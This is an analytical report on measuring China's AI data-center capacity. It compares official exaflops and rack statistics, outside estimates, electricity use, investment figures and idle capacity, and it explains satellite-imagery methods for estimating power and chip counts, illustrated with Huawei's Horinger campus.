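| Date | China (exaflops) | Eight hubs (exaflops) | Hub share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 780 | 620 | 79% |
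| End of 2025 | 1,590 | About 1,270 to 1,380 | About 80 to 87% |
| March 2026 | 1,880 | Over 1,500 | Over 80% |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | Nearly 2,160 | Nearly 90% |

The apparent rise in the hubs' share in spring 2026 may not be real. If the hubs had held exactly 80 percent in March, capacity outside them would have fallen from 376 exaflops to about 240 in three months, even though operators were adding chips across the country. More likely, the March share was already around 87 percent, or officials changed what they counted as part of a hub.

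A high hub share shows that Chinese AI hardware is normally in the hubs, but it doesn't mean that most AI chips have moved west, since four of the hubs surround big cities.

### Why outside estimates differ

SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, has mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities belonging to over 60 operators. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the existing fleet at more than 24 gigawatts, excluding about 20 gigawatts of projects with delivery dates and another 30 gigawatts that developers have only announced. According to the paper, published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15.

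Estimates can differ this much without anyone having miscounted, because "China's data center capacity" can mean several things. Adding SemiAnalysis's planned and announced projects to its existing fleet gives 74 gigawatts. An estimate of AI capacity alone might instead start from the official petaflops. If those all came from H100s, the chips and their servers would need about 2 gigawatts of IT power. Older, slower chips would need more, but AI would still account for a small part of the whole fleet.

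Even for existing data centers, the official rack count works out to 34 gigawatts at the nominal 2.5 kilowatts per rack, while SemiAnalysis finds 24 gigawatts. The gap is probably partly because SemiAnalysis's map of 60 operators misses small data centers, and partly because many racks never draw the full 2.5 kilowatts. SemiAnalysis's total is close to the 24.5 gigawatts for racks that hold equipment, but this is probably a coincidence, because SemiAnalysis counts built capacity whether or not a customer has filled it.

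A third number comes from electricity use. BloombergNEF expects Chinese data centers to use 329 terawatt-hours by 2030, up 151 percent, according to The Star. That implies about 131 terawatt-hours at the start of the forecast period, or an average draw of 15 gigawatts. Very large Chinese facilities had an average PUE of 1.34 at the end of 2025, Global Times reported. If that ratio held everywhere, the computing equipment would draw about 11 gigawatts, a third of the nominal 34.

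BloombergNEF's implied figure of 131 terawatt-hours is plausible. The Chinese research official whom Wang quoted in 2022 said 10,000 standard racks use at least 100 million kilowatt-hours a year. At that rate, 13.73 million racks would use at least 137 terawatt-hours, which is within 5 percent of BloombergNEF's figure. The rack count and the electricity estimate can both be about right because many racks are empty and servers seldom draw their full rated power.

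ChinaTalk's count of chips can be used to check the petaflops. Its total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article estimated almost the same total from the computing that Chinese models need, but the range is so wide that the agreement is only weak evidence for the total. About 1.03 million are in data centers abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. The remaining 1.8 million are in China: about 0.46 million from legal imports, 0.45 million from smuggling and 0.90 million from Chinese chipmakers.

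The official total of 1.59 million lies between ChinaTalk's two estimates of the domestic total, 1.4 million without smuggled chips and 1.8 million with them. ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips alone, 0.19 to 1.35 million, is too wide to show whether operators report some smuggled chips and hide the rest. The comparison does support the rough scale of the official total, which is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of five.

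The official total's rise of about 810,000 petaflops between the middle and end of 2025 is harder to explain. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought in 312,000 H100-equivalents in all of 2025, and the 0.90 million it attributes to Chinese chipmakers took years to accumulate. Some of the rise may therefore come from chips that operators had bought earlier and only then installed or reported. An analyst who treated the whole increase as new purchases could mistake what was partly a delay in installation or reporting for a sudden national mobilization.

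China's domestic statistics don't count chips abroad, so a Chinese company could train a frontier model in Malaysia without adding a rack or a petaflops to any Chinese total. ChinaTalk argues that network delay probably rules out chips abroad for large-scale training, but that argument is weak because a company can keep an entire training run inside one data center.

### Electricity in one cluster

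Local electricity figures cover a smaller area, so a large site stands out more. In *China's Data Center Boom: A View from Zhangjiakou*, Stokols reports that the city's data centers consumed 1.859 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, an average of 212 megawatts for the whole cluster. At a PUE of 1.34, about 158 megawatts would reach the computing equipment.

A site with 100,000 H100s running at full power would draw about 165 megawatts at the same PUE, or 1.44 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Adding it to Zhangjiakou would raise the cluster's 2024 consumption by more than three-quarters, but BloombergNEF's national figure by about 1 percent.

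An increase of three-quarters would justify a closer look at Zhangjiakou but would not identify the cause. Several ordinary cloud halls could together use as much electricity as one AI site, and electricity use alone doesn't show whether a site is doing training or inference. Annual figures also arrive late, so a site that opened in January could run for a year before it appeared in them. Local statistics may miss power that a data center takes directly from a wind or solar farm, because that power never passes through the public grid.

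### One site in a national total

Jiangsu, a province north of Shanghai, had 284 data centers in operation at the end of 2025, with a combined 65.51 exaflops of intelligent computing, according to the Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). That averages about 231 petaflops per center, but the total would be the same if one center held half of the computing and the other 283 shared the rest.

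The totals include many small sites. Articles published alongside Lian's describe a center in Meishan, Sichuan, with 232 petaflops and one in Taizhou, Zhejiang, with 400. The Meishan center's work includes processing satellite images of farmland, and the Taizhou center serves local manufacturers. It would take 250 centers the size of Taizhou's to equal the computing behind Grok 4.

Official totals also differ by more than the capacity of a frontier training site. For the end of June 2026, the industry ministry reported 2,185 exaflops of intelligent computing, while the head of the National Institute of Data Development reported 2,400, according to Internet Info Agency. The ministry's figure is at 16-bit precision. The institute's almost certainly is too, because its reported growth of 50.9 percent implies an earlier total that matches the 16-bit figure for the end of 2025. The difference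 of 215 exaflops is about twice the capacity xAI used for Grok 4.

Ordinary growth in computing capacity could also hide a new training site. The ministry's total rose by an average of 116 exaflops a month in the year to June 2026, so a Grok 4-sized group of chips equals less than a month of growth. A frontier training site in late 2026 would probably be larger. A site with 500,000 H100-equivalents would equal more than four months of growth and might produce a visible jump, provided that it opened all at once and its owner reported it. But the increases in the data authorities' figures already vary widely, from 290 exaflops in the first quarter of 2026 to 520 in the second.

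The projects now under contract would make a large site even less conspicuous. China Mobile has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). This one state operator has ordered about as much capacity as RAND's $200 billion would buy. Such orders belong in the baseline, although China Mobile hasn't built all of that capacity yet and the contracts may take years to complete.

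Chinese officials have better data than they publish. Their national platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities at the end of 2025, according to Global Times, and by March 2026 it was connected to 72 percent of the country's intelligent computing capacity, CGTN reported. An official with access to the records of individual facilities could probably find an unusually large one quickly. The national total also includes the 28 percent that was not connected, about 510,000 petaflops, which is enough for five clusters the size of the one used for Grok 4.

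## What project surveys and site visits found

Official totals don't show who built each data center, so researchers and reporters have listed projects individually and, in a few places, visited them. Andrew Stokols of Singapore Management University compiled the most detailed public list. He scraped news reports, government websites and company announcements for data centers in the clusters, then sorted the promised investment by place and operator. He put the dataset in Harvard's public archive in 2024.

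Sinocities reported that Stokols had counted 239.9 billion yuan (about $33 billion) in finished and planned projects by May 2024. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* later put announced projects at nearly 300 billion yuan, almost three-quarters of the 400 billion that planners expected. In March 2025 Stokols gave a figure of 240 billion yuan for the end of 2024, probably reusing the May figure.

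This list includes projects once they are announced, so a park that exists only as a signed agreement can count as much as a running data center. Stokols notes that some of the projects had not broken ground. The list measures projects in yuan, not megawatts or chips. Because it omits unannounced projects, it is no better than the plan documents at revealing a covert site.

Counts of China's data centers vary widely. Stokols cited about 400 nationwide and thought 700 might be closer, although Jiangsu province alone reported 284 at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis has mapped more than 1,000. An official at the research institute CAICT said in June 2025 that the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centers, according to a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2025). The last figure must include thousands of small server rooms, so an analyst comparing two lists first has to check the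 minimum facility size in each.

### Who builds where

Around Hohhot, Stokols found mostly state-owned companies. China Telecom and China Mobile had large data centers there, and three national banks were planning their own. Ulanqab, which is less than two hours from Beijing by fast train, had attracted more private investment, including Apple's second Chinese data center and sites for Huawei and the video platform Kuaishou. In Zhongwei, most of the announced data centers belonged to the three state telecom operators. Across all the clusters, China Mobile and China Telecom invested the most, followed by Huawei, while Alibaba and Tencent were minor investors.

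Hanso compiled a similar list from a Chinese trade website. Its 29 investors include five banks and the household appliance maker Midea. These companies have records to store and business software to run, so their presence fits ordinary computing better than frontier training.

The mix of companies in a cluster can change quickly. By August 2026, Zhongwei had ten large data center parks, and Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Meituan and ByteDance based data operations there, according to Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026). An analyst using the 2024 list might think a private internet company's arrival in Zhongwei was unusual, but Hanso's list already had Tencent, Baidu and Amazon's cloud business in Ningxia in 2025.

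The owner of a data center is often not its user. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma 2026) suggests that Chinese technology companies rely as much on state-backed data centers as on their own, which may help explain why the four largest spend only about an eighth as much on AI infrastructure as their American counterparts. State telecom operators own a third of national capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. A China Mobile building in Gansu is therefore normal and may well hold a private company's servers.

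Project names can also mislead, because a developer may use "AGI" in a name only to attract tenants. In September 2026, the chairman of Runze, a private data center company, described the industry's next product to Xinhua as a gigawatt-class "AGIDC", a data center for the age of AGI.

### The money

In August 2024 Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, said that direct investment in the eight hubs had reached 43.5 billion yuan (about $6.1 billion) and that the total, including the further investment this had drawn in, was more than 200 billion yuan. Stokols and Tom's Hardware's *China invested $6.1 billion in a state data center project* both treat the 43.5 billion as government money. Hanso calls it direct investment, which could include spending by companies. If the 43.5 billion was all state money, each yuan from the government came with about 3.6 yuan from elsewhere.

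Later figures are much larger. Site Selection's *How to Pick Your Hub* cites the Tianjin cyberspace office for a total of more than 1 trillion yuan since the 14th Five-Year Plan began in 2021. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that Ulanqab alone had attracted 84 data center projects worth more than 500 billion yuan by the end of 2025.

| Period | Yuan | What the figure covers |
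|---|---|---|
| To mid-2024 | 43.5 billion | Direct investment in the eight hubs |
| To mid-2024 | Over 200 billion | Direct investment plus what it drew in |
| To May 2024 | 239.9 billion | Finished and planned projects found by Stokols |
| Later in 2024 | Nearly 300 billion | Announced projects found by Stokols |
| To end of 2025 | Over 500 billion | 84 projects in Ulanqab |
| From 2021 | Over 1 trillion | All investment attributed to the program |

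The Ulanqab figure probably includes money that developers have promised but not yet spent. Taken at face value, the last two rows would put about half of the whole program in one city of less than 2 million people. An analyst therefore can't read these rows as a growth curve.

The program's early investment of 200 billion yuan (about $27 billion at the time) would pay for roughly 0.9 gigawatts of AI data centers at $30 billion per gigawatt, Epoch AI's figure for typical American costs. But the hubs had more than 1.9 million racks in August 2024, or about 4.8 gigawatts of nominal IT power if these were standard racks. Many of the racks were older than the program, and most of the rest must have been empty or held equipment much cheaper than AI chips.

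The state's share also looks small beside RAND's hypothetical crash program. The state took more than two years to spend its 43.5 billion yuan, which equals about 3 percent of RAND's $200 billion. The full trillion yuan, about $148 billion, is closer to RAND's figure, but it is spread over more than five years and many investors.

Government purchases deserve a closer look because an official has to approve each one. Reuters reviewed procurement documents and found that state investment in computing centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Another 12.4 billion followed in roughly the first half of 2025, most of it in Xinjiang. The 2024 total was about $3.5 billion, less than 2 percent of RAND's amount, although a crash program might also produce a tenfold rise followed by a concentration in a remote border region.

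The projects Hanso found in Xinjiang also have a regional explanation, as officials hope to sell computing from such sites to Central Asian countries. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organization that runs towns, farms and businesses there, is responsible for 37 data centers and was building ten more in 2025. A 2.3-billion-yuan project in Shuanghe, 50 kilometers from Kazakhstan, has a planned capacity of 5,000 petaflops. At 16-bit precision, that equals 5,000 H100s, a twentieth of the number xAI used for Grok 4.

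### Plans and buildings

Construction in Zhongwei fell far behind the plan. Groenewegen-Lau reports in *Oceans of data lift all boats* that the city moved wolfberry and watermelon farmers off their land for a data center park meant to raise Ningxia's total from 30,000 racks in 2020 to 720,000 in 2025. If these were standard racks, the target was 1.8 gigawatts of nominal IT power.

In 2026 the company behind a solar and wind project in Zhongwei put the electricity demand of the city's existing and upcoming data centers at 2.29 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 261 megawatts. At the minimum of 100 million kilowatt-hours a year per 10,000 standard racks, that could supply at most 229,000 racks. If the company's figure covers the whole cluster, Zhongwei will have less than a third of the planned racks even after the next buildings open.

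Contracts in Qingyang showed early that the target of 150,000 new racks by the end of 2023 was unrealistic. Yang and He reported in June 2022 that China Telecom did not plan to deliver the first racks of its local project until December 2023. Seven projects had started by then, with a combined investment of just under 2 billion yuan.

In Ulanqab, by contrast, Bloomberg's reporters saw cranes over unfinished data centers in 2026, and a food vendor told them that hundreds of workers came by every day, according to The Star. The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape*, citing the financial outlet Yicai, reported more than thirty data centers in the city's Chahar High-Tech Zone, with more parks under construction. The city's 84 projects may include several for one site and others that developers haven't begun, so the project count is a poor guide to the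 number of buildings.

Electricity use confirms that the buildings in Ulanqab are in use. Data services there consumed 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 85 percent from a year earlier. The average draw rose from about 500 to about 920 megawatts. That increase is almost three times the roughly 150 megawatts that a site with 100,000 H100s would need at the hubs' required PUE of 1.2, though it did not necessarily go to a single site.

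An analyst who updates a list of Chinese data center projects only once a year can miss a project's entire construction. Caixin Global reported that developers in Ulanqab can assemble an AI data center from factory-made modules in 100 days. An ordinary Chinese project takes 6 to 12 months.

The industry looks more established in Gui'an. Data centers already used 60 percent of the area's electricity in 2023, according to Stokols. Based on a visit to Gui'an by AFP journalists in July 2026, The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026) describes the constant low hum of Huawei's largest data center, a group of European-style buildings with a clock tower and an arched bridge. The hum shows that equipment is running, but it doesn't identify AI chips because ordinary servers also need fans.

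### Whether computing moved west

*“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a ChinaTalk article by Irene and Nick, argues that the program's westward shift is largely an illusion. Its main evidence is a 2025 CAICT ranking of provinces in which Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu come first, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. The article says that most new capacity goes to cheaper land outside rich eastern cities, and that half of the official hubs were never remote.

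Other evidence seems to contradict them. BloombergNEF found in September 2026 that more than half of China's data center pipeline is in the north and northwest, including Inner Mongolia. It expects that region to become the country's largest source of computing capacity by 2028. Ma's map, drawn from public sources, shows the largest data center clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia.

These sources mostly measure different things. CAICT ranked what provinces already had, while BloombergNEF's pipeline consists of unfinished data centers. BloombergNEF says that the north and northwest have a much smaller operating fleet, and that the region could reach a third of national capacity in use by 2030, which would still leave two-thirds elsewhere.

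The two research groups' findings can both be right, because a region can have a fifth of existing capacity and half of planned capacity. SemiAnalysis counts 24 gigawatts of existing capacity and 20 gigawatts of dated projects. If half of the new 20 gigawatts goes to the north and northwest and brings the region to a third of the resulting 44, the region has less than 5 gigawatts today, or about a fifth of the national total. This is only an illustration, because the two groups measure capacity differently.

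Another reason Ma's map is compatible with the CAICT ranking is that a province such as Jiangsu can have a large total spread over hundreds of modest data centers, while Inner Mongolia has fewer, larger parks that stand out on a map.

Geographic labels add to the confusion. Planners count Ulanqab as part of the west because it is in one of the program's four less developed hubs. But it is only 350 kilometers from Beijing, with a network delay of 4 milliseconds, so it also nearly fits Irene and Nick's theory that data centers are moving to the outskirts of big cities. Zhangjiakou, in Hebei, is even closer to Beijing. It is one of the program's ten clusters, yet it helps put Hebei at the top of a ranking that Irene and Nick use as evidence against the program.

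The ranking may also be out of date. If both governments counted at the same precision, fourth-place Guizhou had about twice as much intelligent computing capacity as third-place Jiangsu by the end of 2025.

The NDRC justified the program partly by saying that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. Irene and Nick reply that operating costs are small compared with the price of buildings and chips, and cite an estimate that electricity is about 5 percent of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt AI data center. That estimate holds up at Ulanqab's price of up to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour. A gigawatt site there would spend about $1.4 billion on power in three years, or 4 percent of its three-year total if it cost $30 billion to build and equip.

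Electricity is a small share of the total cost, but it can still decide where a company builds, because chips cost about the same in Ulanqab as in Shanghai. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* gives solar power prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west and up to 0.43 yuan in some eastern regions. That gap of 0.24 yuan would save a gigawatt site about 2.1 billion yuan ($310 million) a year. Caixin Global gives a saving of 5 billion yuan, which probably assumes an unusually expensive alternative site, since that site would have to pay about 0.9 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Ulanqab can also offer a developer a gigawatt of power, while high prices and energy quotas limit growth around Shanghai.

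According to a 2021 report that Irene and Nick cite, 87.5 percent of China's data center specialists worked in North, East and South China. In standard Chinese usage, "North China" includes Inner Mongolia, where Ulanqab is, so the figure is a good argument against Gansu or Ningxia as training sites but is little help in judging Ulanqab. The figure also predates the construction boom.

Distance is a bigger problem for companies that send data back and forth every day. Hanso reports that a leased 1-gigabit line costs about 160,000 yuan a month and can make up 75 percent of the cost of some computing tasks. Data from Qingyang goes west to Lanzhou before turning back toward Xi'an and the east. Many eastern companies have kept their routine work near home.

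Sources disagree about what the western data centers are for. Irene and Nick say the centers serve the inference needs of a thinly populated region. Wang Chaoyang, a manager at Alibaba Cloud, told Caixin that companies are moving training west for cheap power and keeping inference in the east, near users. Wang said groups of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips are now west of the Hu Huanyong Line, a diagonal line that separates China's crowded east from its sparsely populated interior.

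Wang has an interest in promoting Ulanqab, since Alibaba Cloud runs nearly half of the city's data centers. But local inference can't explain the data centers there, because the city's data services used more than 2,000 kilowatt-hours per resident in six months. Most of the computing must be for people or companies elsewhere. Irene and Nick have a stronger case in some other hubs, where a newspaper under the industry ministry found in March 2026 that general-purpose computing still dominated.

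The baseline needs to include some places in the east, whether policy or the market moved the data centers. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that the coastal town of Shatian in Guangdong announced a 100-billion-yuan computing park on a barren island in July 2026. Jiashan, a county bordering Shanghai, opened a 15,000-petaflops center for training AI models and plans to double it. An analyst who watched only Gansu and Inner Mongolia would miss both sites.

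### Idle capacity

Some developers were running out of space while others had more than they could fill. Operators across the hubs had installed more than 1.9 million racks by August 2024 and filled about 1.2 million, or 63 percent. But in 2025 a Beijing telecom industry association found rack occupancy of only 34 to 41 percent in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters, according to Hanso. Many western data centers were storing data rather than processing it, and some analysts had begun to call the program "Eastern Data, Western Storage".

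Irene and Nick retell a bad case from the official newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. A western city had built an AI computing center more than 20 kilometers outside town, where land and clean energy were cheap. Less than half of its rack space held equipment, and the installed servers ran at less than 30 percent of capacity, so the center was doing less than 15 percent of the work it could have done with full racks running at capacity. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

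The same newspaper counted nearly 150 AI computing centers in operation in late 2024 and nearly 400 more under construction or planned. TechSpot, citing MIT Technology Review, reported more than 500 projects announced in 2023 and 2024, of which at least 150 were complete. The numbers are close enough that both outlets may have used the same count, so the second report adds little independent support.

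Local governments had reasons to build data centers before finding customers. A project manager told Reuters that investors and officials expected the government and state-owned companies to become buyers. When too few did, the projects began to fail. Reuters found 11 cancellations in 2023 and more than 100 over the next year and a half. The Strategist reports that Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

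In early 2025 the NDRC began a national review and tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after March 20. It barred local governments from joining small computing projects, and a person familiar with the plans said developers would have to show a purchase agreement and a minimum level of use. Meanwhile, the industry ministry was working with the three telecom operators on a national cloud service to sell unused capacity. Because this service grew out of a surplus, it is more likely a commercial effort than a crash program, though state scheduling of computing across the country can resemble one. Many of the centers also use a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips, which are hard to combine.

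Complaints about overbuilding and reports of scarcity both continued in 2026. SemiAnalysis found high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity and traced both to the Chinese data center industry's origins in what the trade calls retail business, in which many customers each rent a few racks. AI companies want whole halls or buildings with far more power per rack, so an old hall can stay vacant while an AI company nearby waits for space. GDS and VNET, two large private landlords, signed orders for 1.3 gigawatts of whole-hall or whole-building space in the first half of 2026.

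Alibaba Cloud also ran out of capacity in Ulanqab when demand jumped in late 2023. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, a Shanghai network executive said, "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time." The article describes mismatches by chip model, time of day and region.

### What "empty" means

Reports of idle data centers often mix three conditions: unrented space, empty racks, and idle chips. The Strategist, for example, compares utilization of 20 to 30 percent with an official goal of 60 percent, which is for rack occupancy. The 20 to 30 percent figure probably comes from the Reuters story, whose sources didn't say what they had measured. If they meant chip use, a center could meet the 60 percent goal while its chips ran at 20 percent.

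An observer outside a data center can't tell whether its space is rented. A finished shell with dark windows may have no tenant, or its tenant may have signed a lease a year ago and be waiting for chips. The construction date helps a little. Zhongwei now rewards builders only after they have found customers and installed equipment, and the NDRC's review made speculative projects harder to start elsewhere, so a shell built in 2026 is more likely to have a customer than one built in 2023.

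Empty racks matter more to a government that needs computing capacity quickly. China had 15.56 million standard racks in service in June 2026. If the industry ministry's utilization rate of 71.4 percent for that month is rack occupancy, about 4.5 million of them were empty. Their nominal power comes to 11 gigawatts, more than the 7 gigawatts that RAND's $200 billion would buy. In theory, a crash program could use them, but they are spread over many sites, and most of the older halls would need refitting first.

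Low rack occupancy can also occur in a hall that has no spare power. Suppose a hall has 1,000 cabinets and enough power for 2.5 kilowatts in each. If a tenant installs AI servers that draw 15 kilowatts per cabinet, the hall runs out of power after about 167 cabinets. It then cannot take another customer, although its rack occupancy is only 17 percent. An observer should check how much electricity a data center uses before dismissing it as mostly empty.

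Idle chips are the hardest of the three to recognize, because the racks are full and the tenant may be paying for them. The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) reports a State Information Center finding that ordinary processors in companies' own servers were busy less than 5 percent of the time. This doesn't show that AI chips in the western hubs are idle.

Idle AI chips in one large building would concern an observer worried about a crash program more than empty space would, because their owner could start a training run on them much faster than anyone could build and equip a new site. The run would require enough compatible chips with fast connections between them. A city's AI center with a few hundred petaflops and a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips doesn't meet those requirements, even if it is mostly idle.

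## What satellite images show

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts can therefore count the fans even when they can't go inside to check for empty racks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group uses these counts to estimate power and computing capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by an imagery analyst who also contributed to Epoch AI's project, examines how far the images can be trusted.

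### Finding a site

Researchers at Epoch AI usually learn of a data center from a company announcement, a news story, a database or social media, and then look for it in satellite images. If they know only the county, they search Google Earth and free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2. Each Sentinel-2 pixel covers a square of ground ten meters wide, which is enough detail to show cleared land and new roofs. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large clearing there with buildings that matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

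Cooling units, backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units are boxes with fans on top, placed on the roof or around the building. Backup generators are plainer boxes in a row along a wall, sometimes with exhaust stacks. The substation takes power from the grid. American substations are usually open gray lots full of metal equipment, but Chinese ones are often inside a rectangular building with cables coming out.

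When substations are indoors, analysts lose a useful way to check a site's power supply. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists describes two outdoor substations of similar size. The local utility had said that one would supply 150 megawatts, so the other could probably supply about as much, and the utility later announced another 150 megawatts. Analysts can't make this comparison in China when the substation equipment is inside closed buildings, so they have to rely more on the cooling.

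Because the search starts from published reports, images are better for checking known sites than for finding secret ones. According to the Federation's report, even very large data centers can look too generic to identify without a known location. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. More than half of all capacity is probably missing from the database for ordinary reasons, so a Chinese site's absence from it is no sign that someone has hidden the site.

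Images are also a good check on announcements. In April 2025 the developer Khazna said that the steel structures of its new data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that a photograph from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and that the structures were only nearing completion in August. Free images would have been enough to check whether Qingyang was putting up enough buildings to meet its target for new racks, but not whether the racks had been installed.

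### From fans to megawatts

An analyst first has to identify the type of cooling unit. A cooling tower gets rid of heat by evaporating water and has a few large fans, often several meters across. An air-cooled chiller is a box with many small fans in a grid. Counting the small fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. Its researchers then use two formulas:

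IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units must also remove. The researchers assume a peak PUE (the PUE at full capacity) of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless they have better information.

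A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 megawatts of cooling by standard conversions. Since cooling capacity lies between IT power and total power, a peak PUE of 1.2 would put the building's IT power between 175 and 210 megawatts.

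Few estimates are likely to be that accurate. Product specifications suggest that real capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's results with another figure, such as a known number of chips, they were between 77 and 118 percent of it. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy because the researchers had tuned it on the same data. Their additional analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For a site estimated at 170 megawatts, that range is about 121 to 238 megawatts.

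The error can be much larger if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, more than the 1.246 gigawatts that Epoch AI now gives for the largest data center it knows of. They realized that the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A mistake that only doubled the power estimate for a Chinese building might have looked believable, and analysts could not have corrected it from the photograph alone.

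### From megawatts to chips

The next formula divides IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in an AI server, while IT overhead covers the remaining computing equipment in the building. For non-Nvidia chips, Epoch AI combines the two into a factor of 1.74, which means the AI chips use 57 percent of the IT power.

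An analyst must know the type of chip to use this formula, and no photograph of a roof can show it. Unless a company has disclosed the type, the researchers look at which chips the owner was acquiring at the time and assume a delay of about three months between sale and use. They then convert the result into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak speed per chip ÷ peak speed of one H100

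Both speeds are at 8-bit precision, and the H100's is 1.979 petaflops. An analyst can count the fans directly but has to estimate the power from a model and the computing capacity from a model plus sales records.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The most detailed public study of a Chinese site is *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, owns the campus, which is near Hohhot and shares its name with the program's Horinger cluster. Land clearing began in October 2023, after an official ceremony, and the new buildings replaced villages, none of which suggests secrecy.

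The campus has three zones, West, South and North, whose three-story buildings are nearly identical but have very different cooling. In August 2026, one North-zone building had three cooling towers and several small chillers on its roof, and its neighbor had no visible cooling equipment. Two South-zone buildings had many more cooling towers and chillers. Modern AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone is unlikely to hold powerful AI chips.

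This comparison is stronger than most because the three zones have the same owner, climate and building design. China's policy of encouraging liquid cooling could explain why Huawei installed cooling towers at all, but not why two zones have many and the third has few. The North zone had not changed for at least six months, so Huawei was probably not still installing towers there when the photograph was taken.

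Huawei could add cooling to the North zone later. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a building-by-building record of the campus, notes that Building 4 in the South zone was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers. Workers had added towers by March 2026, and the building was running in May. The North zone may hold ordinary servers today and AI chips in two years, so an analyst would have to keep buying new images.

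#### Working out the capacity

Leaving out the North zone, Cottier and Bye found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, two in the South zone and two in the West. They estimated that these could support 286 megawatts of IT power.

Epoch AI allows for empty racks by multiplying the buildings' capacity by about 76 percent, the reported rack occupancy for the whole Horinger New Area. This leaves about 217 megawatts. Of that, 46 megawatts are in a West-zone building that had not yet shown signs of operation, and about 170 are in the other three buildings.

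Huawei's sales by date, with a four-month delay before use, imply that the first building holds mostly Ascend 910C chips and some older 910Bs, and that the others hold only 910Cs. Cottier and Bye arrived at about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation, or about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip. They rate a 910C at around 0.76 of an H100, which matches the occupancy rate only by coincidence. With ChinaTalk's rate of 0.34 for the 910B, the sum is:

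105,000 × 0.76 + 8,000 × 0.34 ≈ 82,500 H100-equivalents

Their own total is 81,000, and rounding probably explains the difference. The chips would be about 11 percent of all 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, a large but believable share for its flagship campus.

The 90 percent interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. A 1.4-fold error in the power estimate alone would give a range of 58,000 to 113,000. This is an 80 percent range, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but much of the uncertainty probably comes from the chips and the occupancy rate.

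The occupancy rate is an especially weak part of the estimate. It is an average for a district that also has storage halls and ordinary cloud buildings, and Huawei may fill its AI buildings faster than other operators there fill theirs. It is also based on racks rather than power. The estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100-equivalents if Huawei had filled the three running buildings, and fall to about 53,000 if they were half full. The images therefore don't show whether Horinger has more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

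#### The campus over time

The table gives each building's contribution to the totals in Epoch AI's record, after the correction for occupancy.

| Building | Zone | Running by | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 | South | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 |
| 5 | South | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 |
| 2 | West | December 2026 (estimate) | 46 | 23,000 |
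| 6 | South | February 2028 (estimate) | 135 | 37,000 |

The first three dates come from the photographs that convinced the researchers, so a building may have started weeks or months earlier. Observers still had up to 20 months between the clearing of the land and the first AI building, and almost three years before the campus reached its present size. A crash program with a 12-month deadline would have to build faster.

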